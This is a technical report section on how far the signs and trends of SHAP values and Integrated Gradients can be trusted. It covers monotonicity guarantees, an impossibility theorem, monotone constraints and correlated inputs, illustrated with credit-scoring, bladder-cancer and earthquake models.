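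### Comparing two inputs

Shapley values do worse than Integrated Gradients when users compare one input with another. A lender may know that a payment more than two months late is always a worse sign than a payment one to two months late. The model should then have what Chen calls strong pairwise monotonicity, which means that adding c to the more serious input raises the output at least as much as adding c to the less serious one, whatever the row's starting values. Users would expect the more serious input to have at least as large an attribution per unit, which is the attribution divided by the input's distance from the baseline.

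The risk score min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3) has a ceiling of 0.3. A unit of x₁ always adds at least as much as a unit of x₂, because it adds twice as much while the score stays below the ceiling, and neither adds anything once the score reaches it. Suppose a row has six units of x₁ and one of x₂, and the baseline is all zeros. If x₁ joins first, it adds 0.3 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ joins first, it adds 0.1 and x₁ adds 0.2.

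| | x₁ (six units) | x₂ (one unit) | x₁ per unit | x₂ per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.277 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

The Shapley values make a unit of the less serious input seem to count for more. This is because x₁ reaches the ceiling after 1.5 units, and the other 4.5 units lower its average, while the single unit of x₂ gets full credit in the order where it goes first. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together, so they reach the ceiling at the same time and their attributions per unit keep the ratio of 2 to 1. In general, an input's attribution per unit under Integrated Gradients is its average slope along the line, so if one input's slope is at least as large as another's at every point, its attribution per unit is too.

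A model's output can also level off gradually. In Chen's example, log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂) at the row (4, 1), Shapley attributes about 2.7 to x₁ and 1.3 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients attributes about 3.2 and 0.7. Per unit of input, only Integrated Gradients gives the larger attribution to x₁, which has the larger coefficient.

Chen then found the problem in a credit model fitted to data from Give Me Some Credit, a public competition. Three of the inputs counted payments that were at least 90 days late, 60 to 89 days late and 30 to 59 days late. The model, a sum of small neural networks, was built so that the later a payment was, the more it counted. For a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and none 30 to 59 days late, the Shapley value per payment was lower for the 90-day payments than for the 60-day one. Integrated Gradients kept the right order. A borrower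 who saw the Shapley values might decide to pay off the newer debt before the oldest one.

If Integrated Gradients gives the more serious input less credit per unit, the model must violate strong pairwise monotonicity somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Chen found a violation in an ordinary neural network this way. The same pattern in Shapley values doesn't prove a violation. However, Integrated Gradients needs a model with slopes, which rules out decision trees, and it evaluates the model at values that never occur, such as 1.3 late payments.

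Shapley values do satisfy a weaker pairwise condition, in which the two inputs have equal values in the row and equal values in the baseline. The equal baselines matter for both methods. Chen's example is 4.5x₁ − x₁² + 4x₂ − x₂² at (2, 2), where x₁ counts for more than x₂ whenever the two are equal. From a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 5 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. From (1, 0), they are 1.5 and 4, so the order reverses. It is also reversed per unit of change from the baseline, at 1.5 and 2.

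### Words instead of numbers

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) extends the guarantees to language models that read financial text. Words have no numerical value to raise by c, so the paper uses partial orderings, in which "strong", for example, is more positive than "weak". If replacing one word with another never lowers the model's score, whatever the other words are, the replacement can't lower the Shapley value at that position. The proof is the same as before.

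Their first example uses FinBERT, a language model for financial text, to score sentiment from −1 to 1. A sentence about strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, and a neutral baseline sentence scored −0.04. The word "strong" had an attribution of 0.95. Replacing it with "stable" lowered the score to 0.87. The attribution of "stable" was only 0.57, and that of "earnings" rose from 0.05 to 0.34.

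The order is as expected, but Chen and Guo assume, from the ordinary meaning of the words, that "strong" outscores "stable" in every context. The guarantee requires that the model actually score them that way. This is easy to check because the proof only involves sentences that mix the original wording with the baseline wording, and with two other phrases there are four such contexts.

Another of their examples does give all the scores. A model that assigns companies to sectors scored four versions of a sentence about a "leading marketplace". Adding "AI" raised the probability of the technology sector from 0.24 to 0.82 without the word "lending" and from 0.05 to 0.56 with it. Both changes are positive, so the attribution for "AI" had to be positive too, and it was 0.55.

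Because words have no units, Chen and Guo compare whole attributions instead of attributions per unit. Shapley values satisfy their pairwise axiom, which requires that input α get at least as large an attribution as input β if taking α from the text and β from the baseline always gives at least as high an output as the reverse. The late-payment example is consistent with this axiom. Six units of x₁ alone give 0.3 and one unit of x₂ alone gives 0.1, and the whole attributions, 0.25 and 0.05, are in the same order. The comparison becomes misleading only when x₁'s attribution is divided by six.

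In their largest test, ChatGPT-5.2 scored the risk sections of companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, with each whole heading treated as one input. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before its collapse, scored 10. Averaged over 30 runs, credit risks accounted for 4.04 points, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and the other four headings for about 1 or less each.

All six attributions were positive. Chen and Guo say the sign guarantee ensures this because every heading describes risks. Their argument assumes that adding a heading never lowers the model's score, but with a language model it could. A vague, reassuring heading might well lower it, and a negative attribution would then correctly describe the model.

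### The slope of a SHAP value

Demand monotonicity settles which way a SHAP value can move. How far it moves follows from the same equation. Each step in the Shapley calculation ends at a mixed row, in which some inputs have the row's own values and the rest come from the background. When xᵢ increases slightly, each step grows at the rate of the model's slope at that mixed row. For interventional SHAP with p inputs, this gives

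∂φᵢ/∂xᵢ = Σ w(S) × average over background rows b of ∂f/∂xᵢ (xᵢ, x_S, b_R)

where w(S) is again the Shapley weight.

The slope of the SHAP value is a weighted average of the model's slopes at mixed rows. *Why Groups Matter* writes this out for three inputs and a single baseline, where the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

The actual row appears once in the sum, when S contains all the other inputs, and its weight is 1/p. With 23 inputs, as in the Taiwanese credit table, the local slope at the account gets 4.3% of the weight in the average. The slope of the partial dependence curve, where all the other inputs are drawn from the background, also has weight 1/p. The remaining weight is on rows that combine the account's values with values from other accounts.

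For the applicant with the fully used limit, the lender's model output rises by 6 points per missed payment. Averaged over the background values of credit use, it rises by 4 points. The SHAP value therefore rises by (6 + 4)/2 = 5 points per missed payment, which matches the increase from 9 to 14 above.

A model made of decision trees has no useful slopes, but the equation also works for a move of any size in xᵢ if we replace each slope with the resulting change in output.

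### A bound for near-monotone models

Small reversals in the model can cause only small reversals in the SHAP trend of a given row, because the slope of the SHAP value is an average of the model's slopes at the mixed rows. If none of those slopes is below −e, their average can't be either, so raising the input by d lowers its SHAP value by at most e × d. For tree models, if a given increase in the input never lowers the output at any mixed row by more than some amount, it can't lower the SHAP value by more than that amount.

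A model can also be near-monotone if its reversals are rare but deep. In that case, the SHAP value falls by at most the deepest fall times the weighted share of mixed rows where the output falls. For example, if a model with 23 inputs has an output that drops by 10 points at the actual row and at no other mixed row, the SHAP value drops by at most 10/23, or about 0.43 points. Any rise at the other mixed rows can easily cancel that drop. The share in this bound is of mixed rows, not rows of data, and a model that rises at almost every real case can still dip at combinations that nobody has observed.

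These bounds cover the SHAP trend but not how the model responds at an unusual row. For example, suppose f = x₁x₂, the inputs are independent, and x₂ averages 1. The model's slope in x₁ is x₂, but the slope of the SHAP value is (x₂ + 1)/2, because SHAP weights the actual row and the background average equally. In a row with x₂ = −0.5, raising x₁ by one unit lowers the output by 0.5 but raises the SHAP value of x₁ by 0.25.

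Enouen and Liu's description of SHAP explains the discrepancy. They break a model down into a term for each input and a term for each interaction. An input's SHAP value is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, which is half for two inputs and a fifth for five. Here the model's slope in x₁ is −0.5 and x₁'s own term has a slope of 1, so its interaction with x₂ has a slope of −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The SHAP value of x₁ includes only half of that interaction, so its slope is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

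How often this matters depends on the data. Suppose x₂ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The output then falls as x₁ rises in the 2.3% of rows where x₂ is negative, so the model is near-monotone. The SHAP trend turns downward only where x₂ is below −1, in about 3 rows out of 100,000. It therefore gives the right direction for almost 98% of rows, but the wrong one for nearly all the rows where the output falls. That may be good enough for summarizing the model, but not for explaining the result to an applicant in one of those rows.

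Chen found an example of this in the ordinary neural network for credit scoring. One borrower had three payments at least 90 days late and one in each of the two milder categories. Adding another payment 30 to 59 days late lowered the predicted probability of default by 0.015, which makes no sense for a lender, yet the Shapley value of that input rose. Because the model had nine inputs, the drop at the actual row had a weight of one ninth in the average and contributed only about −0.0017, which increases at other mixed rows outweighed. The Integrated Gradients attribution fell, but it can also fall in a monotone model, so this does not prove that the model reversed direction.

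If an input's interventional SHAP value falls when only that input rises and the background stays fixed, the model isn't monotonically increasing in that input. But a rise in the SHAP value doesn't show that the model is monotonically increasing.

Additive models are the exception because their SHAP trend is the model's own curve, so every dip appears at full depth. An additive model therefore reaches the bound of e × d, which means the bound can't be improved. According to *We Need Explanation Cards*, a plot of SHAP values against the input can mislead for non-additive models even if similar rows have similar SHAP values.

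Between these extremes, the SHAP trend shows a dip if most mixed rows share it. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using 7,291 sites and four inputs. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk, but it did in a gradient-boosted model without constraints, and the average SHAP value for shaking dropped sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). Kumar traced the predictions of such models over the range of shaking for 120 combinations of the other inputs and found a reversal in every one, so averaging did not cancel the dip.

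### What monotone constraints add

All these guarantees depend on an assumption about the model. An impossibility theorem shows that without such an assumption, the sign of a SHAP value can be no better than a guess. Training with monotone constraints makes the assumption true. Koklev describes how the common boosting libraries enforce these constraints. XGBoost and LightGBM reject splits that would move the output in the wrong direction and limit the values at the ends of the branches, while CatBoost adjusts those values in each round.

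If no tree's output falls as an input increases, neither does the sum of their outputs, so one can check a finished model tree by tree. Kumar did this with a solver that either finds a violation or proves that there is none. In 0.6 seconds, it proved that none of the 100 trees in the constrained earthquake model had a violation. Demand monotonicity therefore applies at every site, so with a fixed background, stronger shaking can't lower the interventional SHAP value for shaking.

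The loss of accuracy from monotonicity constraints was mostly tiny in Koklev's credit data, but constraining three of the four earthquake inputs cut accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. Some of the reversals in the unconstrained earthquake model evidently helped it fit the data, even though they contradict soil physics.

Constraints also control only the direction of a response, not its level. Kumar wanted no model to predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. A model with constraints on all four inputs still gave one such site a 50.3% probability of sliding, because the other inputs outweighed the groundwater depth.

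In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 trial patients, using models with and without constraints. They worsened one input at a time to the next value seen in the data and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Across seven inputs that guidelines treat as signs of higher risk, it fell in 47.5% of tests without constraints and in none with them. AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The table gives the share of tests in which the predicted risk fell and, to show how constraints affected SHAP trends, the rank correlation (from −1 to +1) between each input and its SHAP value.

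| Input | Risk fell, unconstrained model | SHAP trend, unconstrained | SHAP trend, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | −0.66 | +0.67 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | −0.85 | +0.88 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | −0.78 | +0.91 |
| Age | 40.0% | +0.34 | +0.91 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | +0.87 | +0.92 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | +0.84 | +0.87 |
| Recurrence rate | 7.6% | +0.78 | +0.79 |

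The SHAP trends were clearly negative for the three inputs with the most reversals, so Abbas and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that SHAP missed the problem. Their conclusion holds for the usual ranking by average size, in which neither stage nor carcinoma in situ made the top ten. The trends did miss the less frequent reversals. The number of tumours had a strongly positive correlation (+0.84), but adding tumours lowered the predicted risk in a fifth of the tests, by up to 11.9 percentage points. The correlations in the constrained model stay below +1 partly because they compare different patients, and demand monotonicity doesn't cover such comparisons.

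The positive trends in the last column don't show how much these inputs matter. After the constraints, stage ranked 17th of 18 inputs by average size, and carcinoma in situ came last. Patients with higher stages had fewer recurrences in this trial, so stage was of no use in the permitted direction and had almost no effect on the constrained model's predictions. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" these inputs instead of reversing their effects. For a constrained input, the developers chose the direction shown in the SHAP plot before fitting the model, and the data determine only the size of the effect.

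## A proof that the sign can be no better than guessing

All the guarantees in the previous section require knowing that the model is monotone, or nearly so. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if the model could instead have almost any shape, no way of reading SHAP values is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at telling whether the output rises or falls as the input increases near a given row.

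### The test of raising or lowering an input

Suppose a user has one row, its prediction and its attributions, but can't look inside the model. The user wants a higher output and must decide whether to raise or lower input i while the other inputs stay fixed. "Raise" is the right answer if the model's average output is higher for values just above the current one, from xᵢ to xᵢ + δ, than for values just below it, from xᵢ − δ to xᵢ. The number δ is the width of each range, for example $1,000 if the input is savings.

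A decision rule turns the attributions into an answer, possibly with some randomness. For example, a rule might answer "raise" whenever the attribution is positive. A rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "raise" when raising is right, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "lower" when lowering is right. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each of these for the model on which the rule does worst.

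A user who ignores the attributions and answers "raise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These sum to 1 for every p, while a perfect rule would reach 2. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only SHAP values can have a sum above 1. The same limit applies to Integrated Gradients and to any other method that is complete and linear ("linear" means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the separate attributions).

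The theorem assumes that some of the background values of input i lie outside the neighbourhood. This is almost always true, because a sample of the training table covers most of the input's range. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments with different slopes. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, but the argument works with steps too.

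### Any slope can go with any attribution

The proof uses additive models, in which an input's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the row minus the curve's average height over the background. The model's behaviour near the row fixes only a short piece of the curve, so whoever builds the counterexample can shape the rest to give the average they want.

Suppose an applicant has $5,000 of savings and a credit score of 10, and δ is $1,000. The background has four rows, with savings of $1,000, $3,000, $8,000 and $12,000. Between $4,000 and $6,000, the score either rises from 8 to 12 or falls from 12 to 8. At all four background values, it is either 3 or 17. Straight segments connect the pieces.

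| Change in score per $1,000, near the applicant | Score at the background values | SHAP value of savings |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 10 − 3 = +7 |
| +2 | 17 | 10 − 17 = −7 |
| −2 | 3 | 10 − 3 = +7 |
| −2 | 17 | 10 − 17 = −7 |

A score of 10 and a SHAP value of +7 can come from a model whose score rises with the input near the applicant or from one whose score falls. The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must output "raise" with the same probability, r. Its sensitivity is then at most r and its specificity at most 1 − r, so they sum to at most 1. The attributions of other inputs can't help, because the two models can use those inputs in the same way.

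The size of the attribution is no more informative than its sign. If the scores at the background values average 10, the SHAP value is 0, even though each $1,000 near the applicant changes the score by 2 points. The SHAP value can also be +7 when the curve is flat between $4,000 and $6,000. Bilodeau and colleagues reach the same conclusion about detecting inputs that the model ignores near a row.

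### Models drawn at random

Nobody normally builds a credit model to mislead its users, so a worst case may never occur. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed a family of models with a random shape,

f(x) = ax² − x

where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the row to explain is x = 1. The slope at the row is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5.

Suppose half of the background is at 0.8 and half at −0.8. The −x terms cancel in the background average, which leaves 0.64a, so the SHAP value is

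φ = (a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

The SHAP value is positive only when a is above about 2.78. For every a between 0.5 and 2.78, the model's output rises with the input at that row, but the SHAP value is negative. A standard normal variable falls in that range with probability 0.31.

For instance, with a = 1, the output is 1.44 at x = −0.8, falls to its lowest point at x = 0.5, and rises back to 0 at the row. The slope at the row is +1, but the SHAP value is −0.64 because the high output at x = −0.8 dominates the background average.

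In this family, the SHAP value is negative for 99.7% of the models, whether they rise or fall at the row. Its sign identifies all the falling models but only 0.9% of the rising ones, so sensitivity and specificity sum to 1.009 even on average. The sign is wrong 31% of the time, less often than a coin toss, because 69% of the models fall at x = 1. A user who always answered "lower" without looking at the SHAP value would be right almost exactly as often.

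The paper's general bound for this family is that the signs disagree with probability at least one quarter. The proof needs a background that averages zero, although the proposition doesn't state this. The background must also be spread out, with a root-mean-square distance from zero of about 0.6 or more. The probability is 15% with a single baseline at 0, and only 2% with a single baseline at 0.8, because the SHAP value is then the change in output over a short step to the row, which is nearly what the slope measures. The 31% therefore depends on the background and the assumed family of models, and isn't an error rate to expect from SHAP in general.

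### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues then tried the test on models trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They retrained a neural network ten times on each, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single fit, and explained the predictions for 20 test rows. They compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the row.

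They reported the results as ROC curves. To draw one, the analyst answers "raise" whenever the attribution exceeds a cut-off, moves the cut-off through its whole range, and plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity. Guessing produces the diagonal, where sensitivity and specificity sum to 1. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often stayed near the diagonal, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME tended to do better.

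These results suggest that the theorem is relevant beyond contrived functions, but the evidence is limited. The paper plots the curves without reporting the areas under them, so it doesn't show exactly how large the gaps between methods are. Twenty rows is a small sample, and the networks date from 2022. All the models were neural networks, whereas many SHAP users work with boosted trees. The question also favors methods that examine the model close to the row, as the gradient does by definition.

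### Does the result depend on the question?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reached a similar conclusion while requiring much less of explanations. They take all the models in some class that give the known prediction for a row, and keep only those that would also have the known explanation. If the remaining models can still produce every pattern of predictions on other rows that was possible before, the explanation is uninformative. An explanation can pass this test without revealing the direction of any input's effect, so failing it is a serious flaw.

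Interventional SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth. A row's SHAP values depend only on the average output and the outputs at points that share at least one input value with the row. A deep enough tree can use tiny leaves that avoid all those points to produce any predictions on a finite sample without changing the row's SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove that explaining any finite number of additional rows doesn't help.

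SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so if it has to fit more than 2ᴷ rows, it has no leaves left for matching an arbitrary explanation. This is less reassuring for boosted models. A sum of 300 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree of depth at most 1,800, so the argument requires a sample of more than 2¹⁸⁰⁰ rows.

The gradient is also uninformative on this broader question if the model can be any differentiable function. It correctly gives the direction at the row itself, but the direction may reverse a very short distance away. The gradient becomes informative only if the slope can't change too quickly.

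*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* includes an example of linear functions with added wiggles, each smaller than some number ε. For these functions, SHAP is a better guide than the gradient. The wiggles can be so steep that the gradient at any point is arbitrary. But they move the model's output by less than ε, so they change each step of the Shapley calculation, and therefore the SHAP value, by less than 2ε. Suppose a score rises by 2 points per $1,000 of savings, with wiggles of less than half a point, and the average applicant has $7,000. An applicant with $12,000 then has a SHAP value between +9 and +11. Anyone who knows how small the wiggles are can conclude that the score generally rises with savings, but not that it rises at exactly $12,000.

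Other impossibility results mainly concern the ranking of inputs or the size of their attributions, not the direction of their effects. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at the same time. The logic-based counterexamples of Huang and Marques-Silva mainly concern the size of attributions.

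### One SHAP value or a whole curve

Enouen and Liu object that a single number can't be expected to pass the theorem's tests, because a SHAP value describes one point and the tests all concern a neighbourhood. They propose moving one input at a time, recomputing its SHAP value at each step, and examining the resulting curve. They prove that if a model has no interactions, any question about it can be answered from these curves.

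In the savings example, the rising model has a score of 3 at the background values, so its SHAP value rises from 8 − 3 = 5 at $4,000 to 12 − 3 = 9 at $6,000. The falling model's SHAP value drops from 9 to 5 over the same range. Two extra SHAP values therefore distinguish the models, which a single value of +7 could not do.

The objection is correct, and it applies to every counterexample in the theorem's proof, because all of them are additive. But it supports using only the SHAP trend, not the sign of a single value. In an additive model, the background average cancels when the user subtracts one SHAP value from another. This leaves 12 − 8, the difference between two outputs, which the user could have obtained directly from the model.

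Enouen and Liu's result is in some tension with that of Günther and colleagues, who prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if each input's curve can be a tree of unlimited depth. The results differ because Enouen and Liu assume that the entire curve is known. In practice, an analyst computes it at a limited number of points and has to assume that it doesn't change dramatically between them.

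For models with interactions, even the entire curve isn't enough to show the direction of an input's effect, because the curve can rise where the model's output falls. Enouen and Liu consider this the real weakness of SHAP and point out that tests that move a single input can't expose it. Their complaint fairly describes the theorem's examples, but it doesn't weaken the theorem for someone who has only one SHAP value per input, as an applicant receiving an explanation typically would.

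In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) respond to the theorem by changing the method. They trace the problem to SHAP's use of background values far from the row, so their version draws absent inputs from a small cloud of points around it. Changing the model far from the row, as the counterexamples do, then hardly affects the attributions. However, VARSHAP measures how much knowing an input reduces the variance of the output, and this is the same whether the output rises or falls with the input. In a linear model with independent perturbations, the attribution of input i is −wᵢ² times the variance of that input in the cloud, where wᵢ is its coefficient. Coefficients of +2 and −2 would therefore give the input the same attribution, so the method can't show whether to raise or lower it.

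*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a more favourable result for SHAP in language models. It applied SHAP to sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract from a language model with a second network. When features were removed while the model processed 100 sentences, SHAP values computed for the individual sentence matched the direction of the effects better than SHAP values averaged over many sentences did. This was also true when only features active in the sentence were compared.

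Single SHAP values can evidently carry some information about direction in trained models, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But removing a feature is much closer to what SHAP calculates than making a small change around the feature's current value. Doing better than an average is also a weak test.

### If the model is known to be monotone

All four savings models in the table above reverse direction somewhere. For example, the score that rises from 8 to 12 near the applicant has to drop back to 3 by $8,000. If such reversals are impossible, the theorem may or may not still hold, depending on where the row lies relative to the background.

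Suppose the user knows that the model is monotone in savings, but not whether it rises or falls. An applicant with $15,000 has more savings than anyone in the background, so the sign guarantee applies. A positive SHAP value proves that the model is increasing, and a negative one proves that it is decreasing. For an applicant with only $500, the signs mean the opposite. In both cases, the sign shows the model's overall direction, but the output could still be flat near the applicant's own savings.

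For the applicant with $5,000, an amount between the background values, the sign is as uninformative as before. The following models all give a score of 10 at $5,000 and change by 2 points per $1,000 around it, and none of them reverses direction.

| Model | Score at $1,000 and $3,000 | Score at $8,000 and $12,000 | SHAP value at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 12 | +4 |
| Rising | 8 | 20 | −4 |
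| Falling | 12 | 0 | +4 |
| Falling | 20 | 8 | −4 |

A SHAP value of +4 can come from either a rising or a falling model, so the argument about r and 1 − r applies again. Knowing that the model is monotone is therefore not enough to make the sign meaningful for every row.

The share of rows at the extremes depends on the input. If the input is continuous and the background is a random sample of 100 rows from the same population, a new row has only a 2/101 chance, or about 2%, of lying above or below all of them. The sign works much better for an input with two possible values, because every row has either the lowest or the highest value. It also works for many rows when the input is a count that is often zero, such as missed payments.

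An analyst can create the favourable case by using a single baseline, since any row with a different value is then either above or below it. The analyst can also keep the background fixed, raise the input and recompute its SHAP value. Because of demand monotonicity and the corresponding property for decreasing models, any change in the SHAP value reveals the direction, wherever the row lies relative to the background.

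### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. To test the effect of raising or lowering an input, the analyst draws some values from just above the present one and some from just below, runs the model on each, and compares the average outputs of the two groups. In the savings example, runs at $4,000 and $6,000 return 8 and 12 for a rising model, and 12 and 8 for a falling one. This method extends the finite difference from earlier in the report to a range of step sizes.

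The analyst needs more runs if the output varies a lot within the neighbourhood. Suppose the model returns probabilities and the true averages on the two sides differ by 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, comparing the averages of n random values from each side gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most exp(−0.01n). With 300 values per side, this bound is just below 5%. A larger difference requires far fewer runs, and a smaller one requires more. Unlike with SHAP, the analyst can make the probability of a wrong answer as small as desired without knowing anything about the model's shape, provided the two averages differ.

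An answer from a finite difference holds only for the neighbourhood the analyst chose. Bilodeau and colleagues see having to specify such details as an advantage, because a SHAP value leaves them unspecified and readers have to guess.

Querying also requires access to the model, which developers and auditors usually have but a rejected applicant doesn't. For people who see only the explanation, Günther and colleagues suggest that the provider include information about the model, such as how complex it is or how quickly its output can change. They still consider explanations without such information useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where a wrong hint does little harm. A lender that wants to tell an applicant which way to change an input could run the model on the changes the applicant is considering and report the results.

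## How correlated inputs can reverse the direction

The guarantees for monotone models hold only for interventional SHAP, which differs from conditional SHAP when inputs are correlated. Suppose debt and income rise together among a lender's customers. To find the average prediction given only an applicant's large debt, the software must fill in incomes. Interventional SHAP draws them from the whole background dataset, including low earners who are unlikely to have borrowed that much, whereas conditional SHAP uses the incomes of people with similar debts, most of whom earn well.

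Under conditional SHAP, the attribution for debt includes what the debt reveals about income, and this can reverse its sign. Interventional SHAP leaves out that information, but it runs the model on input combinations that never occur, where the output may move in the wrong direction.

### The reversal in a linear model

Let x₁ be debt and x₂ income, both normally distributed and standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation r. The lender's risk score is f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The expected value of one input given the other is then r times the other's value. This gives the value function for conditional SHAP.

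| Known inputs | Average score, v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| debt | (b₁ + r·b₂) x₁ |
| income | (b₂ + r·b₁) x₂ |
| both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

If debt joins first, it adds (b₁ + r·b₂)x₁. If it joins second, it adds b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂. The average of the two is

φ₁ = (b₁ + r·b₂/2) x₁ − (r·b₁/2) x₂

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives an equivalent formula. Interventional SHAP gives b₁x₁, whatever the correlation.

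Now let b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = −2 and r = 0.8. Debt then raises the risk score, income lowers it by more, and the two tend to rise together. The model's slope in debt is +0.5, but the trend of the conditional SHAP value is 0.5 + 0.8 × (−2)/2 = −0.3. For an applicant one standard deviation above average in both, debt contributes −1.1 if it is added before income and +0.1 if it is added after. Its conditional SHAP value is the average of the two, −0.5, while its interventional value is +0.5.

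If this applicant's debt rises to 2 while their income stays the same, the score rises from −1.5 to −1, but the conditional SHAP value of debt falls from −0.5 to −0.8. Demand monotonicity therefore fails, even in a linear model. A beeswarm plot would be even more misleading, because income also varies between applicants. Among applicants with the same debt, debt's average SHAP value falls by 0.46 per unit of debt, so the red dots, which mark high debt, lie on the left.

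The trend of −0.3 is halfway between the model's slope with income fixed, +0.5, and the rate at which the average score changes from low-debt to high-debt applicants, whose incomes also differ, −1.1. The trend reverses when r·b₂ has the opposite sign to b₁ and is more than twice as large in magnitude.

The reversal does not require normally distributed inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100x + y and three equally likely rows, in which (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional SHAP value of y falls from about +16 to about −8. In these data, y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 guarantees the 100 points from x, whereas learning that y is 1 leaves x equally likely to be 0 or 1.

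### Credit for inputs the model doesn't use

If b₁ = 0, the model ignores debt, but the formula still gives debt a conditional SHAP value of r·b₂x₁/2. For the same applicant, debt gets −0.8 of the total of −2, and income gets the remaining −1.2. A reader could conclude that the lender rewards borrowing.

Chen and colleagues saw this in their linear model of five-year mortality, which they fitted without body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, interventional SHAP gave it a value of zero. Conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference, and gave the other inputs less credit. Chen and colleagues suggest that a non-zero value could be used to detect when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive input that its developers left out.

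This is consistent with the condition that an input contributing nothing must get zero, because the condition applies to the value function, and debt changes the value function under conditional SHAP.

Conditional SHAP values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that these values change when the table contains a redundant copy of an input. In the debt example, suppose the table lists annual, monthly and weekly income. Debt now joins before all the income columns in a quarter of the orders instead of half. Its trend becomes ¼ × (−1.1) + ¾ × 0.5 = +0.1, so the two redundant columns have changed it from negative to positive without changing any prediction.

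The conditional averages are also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average the predictions over all rows that share the known values, but with continuous inputs, the only such row may be the applicant's own. Whichever input joins first then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that all inputs therefore get equal attributions, with the same sign, regardless of the model. In their linear model of diabetes progression, a tiny amount of noise in the data gave body mass index and sex identical attributions. Analysts can smooth the data or assume a distribution, but the results then depend on how they do it.

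### Combinations that never occur

Interventional SHAP needs no such estimates, but it creates impossible rows. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a census example in which a person whose marital status is "never married" gets the relationship "husband" from another row. Kumar and colleagues describe a table in which one column is the product of two others. In almost every row that mixes values from two different rows, that column no longer equals the product.

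There are no training data in such places, so a model that is monotone on all real data may not be monotone there. Suppose a lender counts late payments over the last 6 months and over the last 12. The 12-month count can't be smaller than the 6-month count. Here are the predicted risks from two models, in per cent.

| Late in last 6 months | Late in last 12 months | Possible? | Model A | Model B |
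|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 2 | yes | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 14 | 2 |

Models A and B predict the same risk as each other for every possible record, and in both, recent late payments raise the risk from 12 to 16. For the borrower with two late payments in each period and a baseline of none, the interventional SHAP value of the 6-month count is (4 + 4)/2 = +4 in model A and (−8 + 4)/2 = −2 in model B. The signs differ because the models predict different risks for a borrower who can't exist.

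*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves that two models that agree on all real data always get the same attributions under conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP guarantees the same attributions only if the models agree on every possible input, including those that never occur in real data. A developer can exploit this difference to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive input.

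Monotone constraints offer some protection, because they also apply to impossible records. If the predicted risk can never fall when either count rises, the output for the impossible record must lie between 10 and 16, which rules out Model B. The SHAP value must then lie between +2 and +5, so its sign is right, but its size still depends on an output that nobody can check against data.

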